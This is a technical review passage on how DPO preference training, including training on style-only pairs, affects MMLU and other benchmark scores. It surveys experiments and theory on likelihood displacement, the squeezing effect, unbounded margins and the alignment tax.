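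MMLU scores can also rise because a model was trained on more examples of question answering. Li and colleagues ran the last phase of pretraining twice from the same checkpoint, once with ordinary text only and once with 7% instruction data added. The added data raised 5-shot MMLU, scored from probabilities, from 43.8% to 51.2%, and lowered HellaSwag from 63.2% to 57.8%. Instruction data contain some facts, but Li and colleagues think they mainly inflate benchmark scores. Preference data built from questions and answers could have the same effect on a smaller scale.

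### A large gain in multimodal models

The largest published difference in favour of DPO comes from models that take images as well as text. Song, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*, joined small Qwen2.5 language models to an image encoder and trained them on millions of examples of images with questions or captions. They then trained each model on 20,000 more examples, using either SFT on the chosen responses or DPO on pairs of chosen and rejected responses. With the 0.5-billion-parameter language model, the MMLU score was 30.7% after SFT and 38.1% after DPO. With the 1.5-billion-parameter one, it was 34.7% after SFT and 46.8% after DPO.

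The SFT and DPO models were trained separately from the same starting point, so their scores aren't a before-and-after comparison for DPO. The 12-point difference at the larger size could mean that DPO raised the score, that SFT lowered it, or both.

Song and colleagues speculate that the preference data overlap with MMLU, since the data include general and scientific questions. Overlap may explain why SFT and DPO differed on MMLU but came within two points of each other on HellaSwag and the arithmetic test GSM8K. It doesn't by itself explain why the SFT models benefited less, because they trained on the same questions and chosen responses.

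Damage from SFT is at least as plausible an explanation. Li and colleagues list an MMLU score of 56.5% for Qwen2-1.5B, a text-only model of the same size from the previous generation, well above the scores of both 1.5-billion-parameter multimodal models. On the science and mathematics subjects of MMLU, the smaller SFT model scored 25.8%, barely better than guessing. Song and colleagues also found that DPO needed much lower learning rates than SFT, and that SFT did much more harm when the new examples looked unlike the earlier training data. With 80% of the examples in an unfamiliar form, the average score on image tests after SFT fell from 62.2% to 53.2%, while the DPO models held steady. The result is therefore stronger evidence that DPO can do less damage than SFT than it is that DPO improves knowledge.

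### Preference scores and knowledge

Developers usually run DPO to make people or an LLM judge (a language model that compares responses) prefer a model's answers. If the judge rewarded knowledge, a rising preference score would be some reassurance about MMLU. In *Style over Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) tested whether LLM judges reward knowledge. They built SOS-Bench from 19 existing benchmarks, grouped into world knowledge, instruction following and safety. Each of its 152,380 items has a known correct answer, so scoring needs no LLM judge. They ran it on publicly available models with different post-training and compared the results with Arena-Hard, in which an LLM judge compares a model's responses to 500 prompts with GPT-4's.

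*Style Outweighs Substance*, published at ICLR 2025, concludes that judges' preferences do not correlate with measures of world knowledge, safety or instruction following. The preprint also claimed that SFT, "and not the PO stage" (preference optimisation), has the greatest effect on these measures. The abstract of the conference version claims only that SFT has a large effect.

Feuer and colleagues examined the judge's reasons by asking it to rate each response on five criteria as well as overall. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO beat GPT-4 overall, with a score of 67.8 against GPT-4's baseline of 50. Its scores for style and completeness were 72.8 and 73.9, but its score for correctness was only 54.4. They then altered this model's responses and measured how much of its overall score it lost:

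| Change to every response | Loss of overall score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made false | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

The changes differ in size, since one false statement leaves most of a long answer intact while sarcasm affects every sentence. Feuer and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini as the judge to save money, and a stronger judge might catch more errors. Even so, a judge that penalises brevity almost five times as heavily as a serious factual mistake will label many pairs by style.

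Their comparison of existing leaderboards is less convincing because it covers only eight leading models. The correlation between Arena-Hard and HELM, a set of tests with known answers, was 0.40, and they call such correlations weak. But the 95% interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.9, so the data are consistent with no relationship or a very strong one.

Many preference datasets, including UltraFeedback and part of the Olmo 3 data, get their labels from an LLM judge, and AlpacaEval also uses one for scoring. Training on even a broad mixture of such data therefore partly teaches style. Ettinger and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter SFT checkpoint on six different preference datasets, which provides a useful test of how this affects MMLU scores.

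| Preference data | MMLU | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | 67.6 | 23.8 |
| Older data, from OLMo 2 | 69.4 | 35.2 |
| Newer responses, GPT judge | 67.6 | 47.5 |
| Same, always including weak models | 68.4 | 44.4 |
| Same, with the worst response as rejected | 68.5 | 47.0 |
| Qwen 3 32B against Qwen 3 0.6B | 68.7 | 46.1 |
| Judge-labelled and Qwen pairs together | 69.4 | 49.8 |

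The newer judge-labelled data doubled the AlpacaEval score but left MMLU unchanged. The older data raised AlpacaEval by half as much and MMLU by almost two points. Preference scores predicted MMLU poorly here, as Feuer and colleagues would expect, but no dataset lowered MMLU. One-point differences between the datasets could come from the random seed.

### Why tuned pipelines understate the risk

The developers of these models checked MMLU scores when choosing how to train them. Ettinger and colleagues tried different learning rates and dataset sizes for DPO, then picked the best checkpoints using a set of tests that included MMLU and informal trials of the model's answers. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the previous generation, describes a similar search over settings for SFT and DPO. Lambert and colleagues used MMLU as a development test for Tülu 3 but kept the harder MMLU-Pro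 out of development to check for overfitting. A DPO run that lowered MMLU scores by five points would have been a poor candidate for release in any of these projects.

Selection of this kind can turn an average loss into a published gain. If a developer tries ten settings, and DPO lowers MMLU by one point on average with a standard deviation of one point, the best of the ten will on average show a gain of about half a point. Real selection is milder because developers weigh many tests at once, but it still biases published scores upward.

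Li and colleagues first considered teaching their model to refuse unsafe requests by using human-written refusals as the chosen responses. The SFT model assigned these responses very low probability, and the team reports that training on them caused catastrophic forgetting and too many refusals. They switched to refusals generated by the SFT model, which avoided both problems. Their published DPO scores come from this second version.

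Too much training can also lower scores. In Ettinger and colleagues' experiments, scores on AlpacaEval and a logic test stopped improving at 75,000 to 100,000 pairs and sometimes fell with further training. Song and colleagues increased their DPO data from 60,000 to 150,000 examples without adjusting any other setting, and the average score on 16 image tests fell from 61.4% to 54.7%. They expect better settings to reduce this drop, and published pipelines have already been tuned in this way.

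Even in the tuned pipelines, DPO lowered scores on some tests other than MMLU. Tülu 3 405B's score on MATH fell from 63.4% to 59.9%, and that of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think fell from 94.4% to 92.4%. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers then raised both above their SFT scores, so comparing only the SFT and final models would not reveal the drops.

The Olmo 3 Instruct preference data are a further reason for caution, because they can teach skills that help on MMLU. About 40% of the prompts concern mathematics, code or science, and many pairs set a capable model's answer against that of a model with a fiftieth of its parameters, so the two answers often differ in whether they are right. Ettinger and colleagues also reduced the difference in style by keeping only chat and multi-turn pairs whose responses differed in length by at most 100 tokens. In their unfiltered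 judge-labelled data, the chosen response was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one in a fifth of the pairs. They accepted lower scores on some mathematics tests in exchange for more concise answers.

The published scores therefore show only that DPO on a broad mixture of preferences need not lower MMLU scores. In these pipelines it usually raised them, at least when the model could write out its reasoning and the developers could discard runs that went badly. A developer who trains once on a few thousand pairs that differ only in tone or length lacks both the useful content of the broad mixtures and the chance to discard a bad run.

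## Theory: how the DPO loss changes responses outside the training pairs

Training on a preference pair about recipe layout can change a model's answer to an exam question on contract law, even though the DPO loss has no term for exam questions. This can happen because lowering the probability of one response raises that of others, and because the model uses the same weights for recipes and for law. Researchers have proved several results about both effects, mostly for models much simpler than real language models. These results explain how DPO could lower MMLU scores, but they don't predict the size of the drop, and most of them are just as compatible with a gain.

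### Likelihood displacement

Because the DPO loss depends only on the reward margin, training can lower the loss while also lowering the average log-probability of the chosen responses. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The lost probability has to go to other responses. Razin and colleagues call the displacement benign if those responses are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

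They produced it with very little training data. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to answer in one token whether it agreed. After a round of SFT, they ran DPO on a single prompt, with one chosen and one rejected token. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts:

| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen token | Some tokens that gained |
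|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 to 0.27 | "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes", "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

When the two tokens had opposite meanings, the probability went to other spellings of the chosen answer, such as in lowercase or with a leading space. A person would read these as the same answer, but a program that accepts only one spelling would mark them wrong. When the two tokens were close in meaning, much of the probability went to tokens that meant the opposite.

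Razin and colleagues explain this by the last step of a language model's computation. The model summarises the text so far in a vector, the hidden embedding, and each token z in the vocabulary has a vector W_z of its own. The inner product of the two is the token's logit, a score that the model then converts into a probability. With a single pair of one-token responses, the log-probability of the chosen token falls faster (or rises more slowly) the larger this quantity is:

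$$\langle W_w,W_l\rangle+\sum_{z\neq w,l}\pi_\theta(z\mid x)\,\langle W_z,\,W_w-W_l\rangle$$

The first term is large when the chosen and rejected tokens have similar vectors. The second is large when other likely tokens lie in the direction W_w − W_l, and a second theorem shows that the tokens best aligned with this direction gain the most. "No" and "Never" presumably share a component for negation, and the subtraction removes much of it, which may be why "Yes" can gain. The two responses in a style-only pair state the same facts, so by analogy the difference between them has little to do with facts and does not ensure that the probability goes to other accurate responses.

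For longer responses, the theorem adds a dependence on the hidden embeddings. Razin and colleagues simplify it into a score that anyone can compute before training, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES). If H is the sum of the hidden embeddings over a response's tokens, then

$$\text{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

and a higher score predicts more displacement. They trained models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with scores from the lowest to the highest. The ranking by CHES matched the ranking by displacement exactly, and the pairs with the lowest scores made the chosen responses more likely. A simpler measure, how many edits turn one response into the other, did not predict displacement. This is a reason to doubt that shared wording alone causes it, although Lv, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*, cite an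 analysis in which tokens common to both responses make the two fall together.

A long rejected response tends to raise the score, because it adds many terms and almost all hidden embeddings in current models have positive inner products with one another (over 99% for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback). In the extreme case where every embedding is the same unit vector, the score is n_w(n_l − n_w), where n_w and n_l are the numbers of tokens in the chosen and rejected responses. A chosen response of 100 tokens and a rejected one of 300 give 20,000, while the reverse gives −60,000. Razin and colleagues found that in pairs with high scores, the rejected response was often the longer one. Training a model to prefer shorter responses should therefore cause more displacement than training it to prefer longer ones.

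The theorems make the strong assumptions that every hidden embedding is a free parameter instead of the output of a network, and that training is a continuous flow instead of a series of steps. The main theorems also cover only a single pair. The ranking by CHES held in real models, which is good evidence that the theory identifies a real cause of displacement on the training prompts, but it is no evidence about other prompts.

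Displacement can also do serious damage without reducing the model's knowledge. When Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, so the model learned to make one kind of refusal less likely than another, and much of the probability shifted to compliant responses. But they note that DPO often improves scores on ordinary benchmarks, and infer that displacement in those cases may often be benign.

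### The squeezing effect

According to *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025), when training pushes down a response that was already unlikely, most of the probability it loses goes to whatever was already most likely. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect and use it to explain why running off-policy DPO for too long makes even the chosen responses less likely.

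Suppose a model gives four tokens probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, and training takes one step of size 1 on the logits to reduce the log-probability of one token. That token's logit falls by 1 minus its probability. Every other token's logit rises by that token's probability, so the most likely of the other tokens gets the largest increase.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
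| Start | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| After pushing down token 4 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| After pushing down token 1 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

Pushing down token 4 lowers its probability by only 0.04, but token 1 gains 0.11 because tokens 2 and 3 also lose probability. A second step raises token 1's probability to 0.81. Pushing down token 1 instead spreads probability over the other three tokens, and after a second step token 2 is the most likely, at 0.53.

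It therefore matters who wrote the rejected responses. A model's own responses consist mostly of tokens it finds likely, and lowering the probability of those tokens tends to spread probability over more alternatives. Text from another source contains more tokens the model finds unlikely, and lowering their probability concentrates it on fewer. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that handle images and text, traces the squeezing effect to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model can already tell apart from the chosen ones. The weight σ(−βm) should become negligible for these pairs, but the study argues that it often doesn't shrink enough.

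The two halves of the loss are also asymmetric. Raising a token's log-probability moves its logit up by 1 minus its probability, so the push fades as the token becomes likely. Lowering it moves the logit down by the same amount, so the push gets stronger as the token becomes unlikely. Only the weight σ(−βm) weakens this downward push.

But the example leaves out the chosen response, which DPO always includes. If token 2 is chosen and token 4 is rejected at the same position, their side effects cancel exactly, so the logit of token 2 rises by 1, that of token 4 falls by 1, and the others don't change. The probabilities become 0.43, 0.49, 0.07 and 0.01, so the chosen token gains probability and the most likely token loses some. This cancellation requires the two responses to have the same preceding text, which is normally true only up to the first word where they differ. After that word, each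 position in the rejected response gets only the downward push. A pair whose responses are worded differently throughout is therefore more prone to squeezing than a pair in which one response just drops a closing sentence.

The formal analysis, like that of Razin and colleagues, uses a simplified model that treats hidden embeddings as free parameters, as the thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) acknowledges. It also covers only one update at a time. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the analysis can therefore be misleading when applied to a whole DPO run, because the upward and downward pushes interact as the model changes.

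Even if squeezing affected the model's responses to exam questions, it would not necessarily lower an MMLU score. In the example, token 1 is the most likely token before and after the squeeze. If the four tokens were the letters A to D, the model would give the same answer with more confidence, which could worsen its calibration but not its accuracy. The score could fall if the most likely token at the answer position were a word that starts a sentence, such as "The", because squeezing would then make a single-letter answer even less likely.

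### The distribution that minimises the loss

Displacement and squeezing concern the route that training takes. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive where it would end if the model could represent any distribution and training found the exact minimum of the loss:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

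Here π_w and π_l are the distributions of the chosen and rejected responses. The result assumes that the two responses in a pair are drawn independently, which is rarely true of real data. It does not require people's preferences to follow the logistic formula behind DPO.

When β is small, the exponent 1/β turns mild preferences into near certainties. Suppose that 60% of the chosen responses are plain prose and 40% are bulleted lists, and that these shares are reversed among the rejected responses. In pairs with one of each, prose is chosen 69% of the time, which is odds of 2.25 to 1. If the reference model writes prose only 20% of the time and β is 0.1, the ratio of prose to lists grows by a factor of 2.25¹⁰, or about 3,300, and the model that minimises the loss writes prose 99.9% of the time.

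If the ratio of chosen to rejected depends only on style, the minimiser of the DPO loss changes how often the model uses each style but not what it says within a style. Accuracy can still fall if the model is less accurate in the style that DPO favours. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time when it writes a long answer and 65% of the time when it writes a short one. If 90% of its answers are long, its overall accuracy is 78.5%. If DPO then makes almost all its answers short, its accuracy drops to about 65%, although it would still be right 80% of the time when asked for a long answer. This could happen on tests where the model writes out its reasoning, but not on tests that only compare the probabilities of four answer letters.

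The formula also applies to each prompt separately and doesn't cover prompts that aren't in the data. Probabilities sum to one, so any probability that a pair's two responses lose between them must go to other responses, as Razin and colleagues observed. A training step on a language model can therefore change the probability of a response that never appears in the data, although Pan and colleagues state that it doesn't. Their statement fits an idealised model in which every response has an independent probability, and in such a model DPO on style pairs could never change an MMLU score.

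### No upper bound on the margin

Pan and colleagues' minimiser exists only if the same response can be chosen in some pairs and rejected in others. In a real dataset most responses occur once, so the ratio π_w/π_l is infinite for a chosen response and zero for a rejected one. The loss then has no minimum that training could reach, because every further increase in the margin lowers it a little. Style data are especially prone to this if the preferred style is always chosen, because the model can then separate all the chosen responses from all the rejected ones by a single feature.

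*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can lower the DPO loss while becoming less likely to write the chosen response. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. A sensible result of training would be 0.8 and 0.05, which gives a margin of 1.4. But a model that gives them 0.04 and 0.00001 has a margin of 6.9 and therefore a lower loss, although it is ten times less likely than the reference model to write the chosen response and puts 96% of its probability on responses outside the training pair. Pushing the rejected response's probability towards zero can lower the loss as far as one likes, whatever happens to the chosen response. Cho and colleagues also found that the rejected response had the dominant effect when they trained a real language model.

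Pan and colleagues conclude from their formula that the quality of the chosen responses matters most, which seems to contradict this. But their conclusion is about the distribution that training aims at, which better chosen responses improve. The rejected response can still dominate the steps towards that distribution. Experiments that vary only the chosen or only the rejected responses, including Pan and colleagues' own, are a better test than either argument.

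In practice, the weight σ(−βm) slows training long before the probability of a rejected response reaches zero. With β at 0.1, the weight drops below 1% once the margin passes 46. If the whole margin came from the rejected response, that response would then be about 10²⁰ times less likely than at the start. For a response of 200 tokens, this makes each token about a fifth less likely on average. With β at 0.5, the weight falls to the same level at a margin of about 9. The lack of an upper bound therefore matters most with a small β, short responses and many passes over the data.

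Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, measured what happens to other tasks as the margin grows. Yuan trained Qwen3.5-4B eight times on 549 pairs about company filings, using LoRA, a version of DPO that averages log-probabilities per token, and an added loss term that keeps the chosen response likely. In 378 of the pairs, the chosen response was a long analysis and the rejected one a shortened version without its numbers and dates, so the pairs differed in content as well as style. Falling probability of the rejected responses accounted for at least 96% of the margin. The effect on three tasks with fixed answer formats was very uneven:

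| Task | Accuracy before DPO | Accuracy after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting three details from a filing | 97.5 | 97.0 |
| Writing a structured tool call | 98.8 | 95.2 |
| Giving a query one of five labels | 93.8 | 63.6 |

The labelling task is the closest of the three to MMLU, since the model has to pick one of a few fixed options. The model's accuracy on it had already fallen to 58.7% when the margin was about 3 (in units that include β). The margin then more than doubled while accuracy recovered slightly, so the size of the margin is a poor indicator of how much accuracy is lost. Some errors were failures of format. When accuracy was lowest, almost a fifth of the answers did not start with a valid label, and the model had often invented labels in the right style, such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2. By the end, the share of answers without a valid label had fallen to about a tenth, but the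 share with a valid but wrong label had kept rising, to about a quarter.

Yuan doesn't attribute the damage to the rejected responses. They account for the margin, but the chosen responses and the added loss term also changed the weights, and the study had no comparison run without that term. The study shows that DPO on one kind of text can badly hurt a small model's performance on an unrelated format, even when the chosen responses stay as likely as before.

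### How the change reaches other prompts

None of these effects would touch an exam question if the model kept separate weights for each prompt. It doesn't, and calculus gives the result of one small training step. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses with respect to the weights, and g_a the gradient for the correct answer a to an exam question q. After a step with learning rate η on one pair, the log-probability of the correct answer changes by approximately

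$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid q)\;\approx\;\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big(g_a\cdot g_w-g_a\cdot g_l\big)$$

An inner product such as g_a · g_w is positive if changing the weights to favour the chosen response also favours the exam answer. If the exam answer is equally related to both responses, the two terms cancel and its probability doesn't change. In a pair that differs only in style, the effects of the shared facts should largely cancel, leaving the relation between the exam answer and the style. An answer such as "B" is very short and has a fixed format. Training a model to be terse could make that answer more likely, and training the model to open with a friendly sentence could make it less likely, even if neither affects what the model knows about law.

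Whether the model answers correctly also depends on how the probabilities of the wrong letters change. If all four letters become less likely by the same factor, the most likely letter stays the same. DPO can lower a score based on letter probabilities only if it changes those probabilities relative to one another, and if the changes hurt the correct answer more often than they help it. The equation allows this but gives no reason to expect it from style pairs.

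Ren and Sutherland's framework is a more detailed version of the same calculation. It separates the model's current predictions on the observed prompt, the similarity between the two prompts as the network processes them, and the push from the loss. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* extends it from SFT to DPO. Such approximations are accurate for small steps, and Wang and colleagues found an almost perfect correlation between a similar estimate and the actual effect of one DPO step. But the gradients change over a whole run, so adding up estimates made at the start of training cannot predict the final score.

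Wang and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on UltraFeedback and had the final model answer prompts that were not in the training data. They then used earlier checkpoints to estimate whether each half of the loss, one for chosen responses and one for rejected responses, had moved the model towards those answers or away from them.

On held-out UltraFeedback prompts, the chosen responses accounted for most of the change in the model's answers, and the rejected ones had no clear effect. On prompts from a different dataset of requests for help, the chosen responses at first moved the model towards its final answers and the rejected ones moved it away, but these effects reversed later in training. Qwen3-1.7B showed a similar reversal. This fits the idea that making rejected responses less likely influences what a model writes on less familiar prompts, but only late in training.

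The next experiment removed the push on rejected responses early in training and, separately, the push on chosen responses later, the phases in which each worked against the final answers. Both removals lowered the model's win rate, so each push had been usefully restraining the other. This is evidence against any simple rule that the rejected responses cause the harm. But win rate measures how much a judge likes the answers, which predicts MMLU scores poorly. Even the unfamiliar prompts were ordinary requests for help, and a four-option exam question is much further from the training data.

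### The tax as an overlap between directions

In *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, Young (2026) describes the idea of shared weights geometrically. Young assumes that the model represents behaviours and abilities as directions in its hidden embedding space. Training for safety shifts the embeddings along a direction v, and each ability has a direction c in which it improves fastest. The total shift has length at most B, a stand-in for the KL penalty. Young writes about safety, but the mathematics is the same if v is the direction of a preferred style.

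The tax rate τ is the squared length of the part of v that lies in the space spanned by the ability directions. With one ability at an angle α to v, it is cos²α. If the ability changes by Δ_C, the largest possible gain in the trained behaviour is

$$\Delta_S=\Delta_C\cos\alpha+\sin\alpha\sqrt{B^2-\Delta_C^2}$$

Suppose the angle between the style and ability directions is 100 degrees, so the two conflict slightly. Training straight towards the style reduces the ability by 0.17B. A developer who allows no loss of ability can still get 98.5% of the change in style, because the shift only has to avoid one direction out of thousands. If this account is right, a small alignment tax mostly results from careless training.

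Because τ is a square, it has no sign. A developer who measured only τ would know how strongly the style and the ability are linked, but not whether training for the style would raise or lower the ability. For example, τ is the same at 80 degrees as at 100, but at 80 degrees the training improves the ability by 0.17B instead of reducing it. At an angle of zero, the equation gives Δ_S = Δ_C, so safety and capability rise together, and the worst case is 180 degrees. Young instead describes zero as the worst case, in which any gain in safety reduces capability.

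Young also derives how the tax depends on model width. Part of the tax comes from a real connection in the data between the behaviour and the ability, and this part remains in a model of any size. The rest arises because a model has to fit many unrelated features into a limited number of dimensions. In a space of d dimensions, m random unrelated directions add about m/d to the tax rate. Young proposes measuring the tax for each task in models of increasing width. If the tax shrinks as width increases, the overlap was accidental.

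The formulas follow from the assumptions, but the assumptions are demanding and Young reports no experiments. The directions must stay fixed during training, the shift must be small, and the abilities must be linear, at least locally. Some training methods already rely on the same geometry. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* and *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* remove the part of each safety update that would affect general tasks. The first includes a proof that the remaining update is the steepest permitted way to improve safety. The proof again holds for small steps, and the method protects only the tasks that the developer used to find the directions.

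The random-direction model predicts very little damage to MMLU scores. If each of the 57 subjects had its own random direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions, a typical size for a 7-billion-parameter model, the tax rate would be about 1.4%. Some subjects would improve, others would get worse, and the average would hardly change. A loss of several points across most subjects would suggest that the training affected something the subjects share, such as the ability to answer a multiple-choice question in the expected form.

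## Experiments with DPO aimed at style

According to the equations, DPO on style pairs could lower an exam score but need not. Several groups have used DPO to change how a model writes and then tested abilities that the change shouldn't affect. Training Gemma 3 12B to avoid clichés produced the clearest loss on MMLU, between two and five points. Two experiments that didn't use MMLU found larger losses on other tasks. In other experiments, DPO changed a model's tone or its moral preferences with no measurable effect on MMLU or MMLU-Pro.

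### Training Gemma 3 to avoid clichés

Language models overuse certain words and phrases. In 2,000 stories by Gemma 3 12B, the name "Elara" was about 85,000 times as frequent as in human writing. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) compiled lists of these patterns and trained the model to avoid them.

The training examples were collected while the model wrote stories. Whenever a banned pattern appeared, a program went back to the pattern's first token, lowered its probability and let the model continue with something else. Each correction produced one example, consisting of the story so far, the pattern's first token as the rejected response, and several plausible alternatives as chosen responses. After "Once upon a time, Princess", for instance, the rejected token might be "Elara" and the chosen ones "Nadia" and "Freya". The examples contain no exam material and the responses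 differ only in one word, so they are about as close to style-only pairs as an experiment can get.

Paech and colleagues trained on these examples with DPO, at a β of 0.1, and with their own method, final token preference optimisation (FTPO). DPO used one chosen token per example and FTPO used several. Both methods updated only the last five layers and the output layer, through a rank-256 LoRA adapter, and training stopped once the model preferred the chosen token in 85% of the examples. In the table of results, GPT-5 scored writing quality out of 100, and the last column gives the percentage drop in the frequency of banned patterns.

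| Training | Patterns on the list | MMLU | GSM8K | Writing quality | Reduction in banned patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 59.0 | 88.8 | 67.8 | – |
| DPO | 2,000 | 54.1 | 84.7 | 63.0 | 82.0 |
| DPO | 4,000 | 54.9 | 86.1 | 58.2 | 80.6 |
| DPO | 8,000 | 57.1 | 86.4 | 54.6 | 81.4 |
| FTPO | 2,000 | 55.9 | 87.6 | 68.9 | 92.4 |
| FTPO | 4,000 | 56.5 | 88.0 | 67.3 | 90.2 |
| FTPO | 8,000 | 59.2 | 88.9 | 67.5 | 83.4 |

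DPO lowered the MMLU score in all three runs, by 4.9, 4.1 and 1.9 points. If Paech and colleagues used all 14,042 questions, each loss is larger than sampling error is likely to produce. But they report only one run per setting, so the size of the loss could change with another random seed. They also don't say how many solved examples the MMLU prompts contained, so it is risky to compare these scores with published 5-shot results.

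Surprisingly, MMLU scores fell most with the shortest list under both methods. Under DPO, writing quality and vocabulary variety fell most with the longest list, so the MMLU loss is not just one symptom of a generally damaged model. The runs may also have differed in learning rate, because the published configuration for the 2,000-pattern run sets it automatically based on the size of the dataset.

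FTPO scored about two points higher on MMLU than DPO at every list size. Under either method, the score was about three points higher with the longest list than with the shortest. In this experiment, the differences between the training sets, and any settings that varied with them, affected MMLU scores more than the choice between DPO and FTPO.

Gemma 3's starting score of 59.0% is low next to the 81.2% that Paech and colleagues measured for Mistral Small. The test format may be partly responsible. In *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), an instruction-tuned Gemma 4 model scored only 29% on MMLU without its chat template, the markers that normally surround a user's message. If the format was already lowering Gemma 3's score, some of the loss after DPO could come from the format lowering it further.

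### How FTPO limits the change

FTPO works directly on logits. Let Δ_c be the logit of a chosen token c minus that of the rejected token, and let d_j be the change in the logit of token j since training began. C is the set of chosen tokens, and T contains those tokens and the rejected one. With the default settings, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FTPO}}=\frac{\sum_{c\in C}w_c\log\big(1+e^{\,2-\Delta_c}\big)}{\sum_{c\in C}w_c}+0.05\,\underset{j\in T}{\text{mean}}\,\max(|d_j|-0.5,\,0)^2+0.4\,\underset{j\notin T}{\text{mean}}\,d_j^2$$

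The first term rewards the model for ranking the chosen tokens above the rejected one. The weight w_c is 1 while a chosen token's logit is at or below the rejected token's, shrinks as the chosen logit rises above it, and reaches zero at a gap of 2 logits, when the chosen token is about 7.4 times as likely as the rejected one. The second term lets the tokens in T move by up to half a logit without penalty and penalises them lightly beyond that. The third penalises any movement in the rest of the vocabulary.

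DPO has no such stopping point. With one-token responses, its reward margin is the change in Δ_c since training began. Suppose "Elara" starts 3 logits above "Nadia" and training puts "Nadia" 2 logits ahead. The first term of FTPO is now zero. The DPO margin is 5, and if β is 0.1, a pair with that margin keeps about three quarters of its original weight, so DPO continues to push the two tokens apart. In Paech and colleagues' experiments, the logits of the DPO model did keep moving away from their starting values. When they raised FTPO's stopping point from 2 logits to 16, which in effect removed it, writing quality fell from 67.9 to 19.6 and the model repeated single words.

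FTPO's penalties apply only at the positions in the training examples, so the changed weights can still affect answers to exam questions. This may be why MMLU scores fell by 3.1 and 2.5 points after FTPO with the two shorter lists, although Paech and colleagues describe it in their abstract as maintaining or improving performance on tests including MMLU. After FTPO with 1,000-pattern lists, Mistral Small lost 0.1 points and Llama 3.3 70B lost 0.2. Paech and colleagues give no DPO results for those two models, so their evidence that DPO lowers MMLU comes only from Gemma.

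The squeezing effect doesn't obviously explain Gemma's losses, because it concerns rejected text to which the model already assigned a low probability, and here the model had just generated the rejected token itself. In a further test with 1,000 patterns, raising β to 1.0 kept DPO's loss of writing quality below 1%, but banned patterns became only 74.7% rarer, compared with 94.4% for FTPO. Paech and colleagues do not report MMLU scores for that test, so it doesn't show whether a larger β would also have protected them.

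### Testing whether an ability is unchanged

Few studies of DPO repeat training often enough to separate the effect of a recipe from random variation between runs. Yuan, whose work on company filings showed how unevenly DPO can affect different tasks, trained with eight seeds and fixed the analysis in advance, after two pilot runs. Accuracy on the labelling task fell from 93.8% to between 48.8% and 76.9%, depending on the seed, so a single run could have shown a loss as small as 17 points or as large as 45.

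Yuan also used an equivalence test, which is designed to show that an ability has not changed much. An ordinary test starts from the assumption of no change, so if it finds none, the ability may be intact or the experiment may be too small to detect the damage. An equivalence test starts from the assumption that accuracy has changed by at least a chosen amount, here five points in either direction. Yuan could reject this assumption only if the whole 90% confidence interval lay between −5 and +5 points. Yuan calculated one interval from the variation between training runs and another from the variation between the 160 questions in each task, and required both to lie within that range. At least seven of the eight runs also had to end within five points of the starting accuracy.

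| Task | Mean change | Interval from runs | Interval from questions | Runs within 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting details | −0.55 | −2.07 to +0.98 | −1.80 to +0.86 | 8 of 8 |
| Tool call | −3.52 | −4.56 to −2.47 | −5.31 to −1.95 | 7 of 8 |
| Choosing a label | −30.16 | −35.65 to −24.66 | −34.92 to −25.47 | 0 of 8 |

Only the extraction task passed. The tool-call task failed narrowly because one of its intervals extends slightly beyond −5. Both intervals exclude zero, so the model very probably did get worse at it. With a five-point limit, a true loss of two points on MMLU could pass as equivalence, although it would matter to many developers.

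The way Yuan scored the answers mattered as much as the statistics. Partway through training, extraction accuracy seemed to have fallen from 97.5% to 61.6%, but only because the model had begun to write a section of a filing as "1" where the answer key had "Item 1", or the reverse. When the scorer treated the two forms as the same answer, accuracy was 98.8%. Yuan found this error in the pilot and adopted the more tolerant rule before the main runs. Formatting differences can't explain the loss on the labelling task, because by the end most of the model's errors were valid but incorrect labels.

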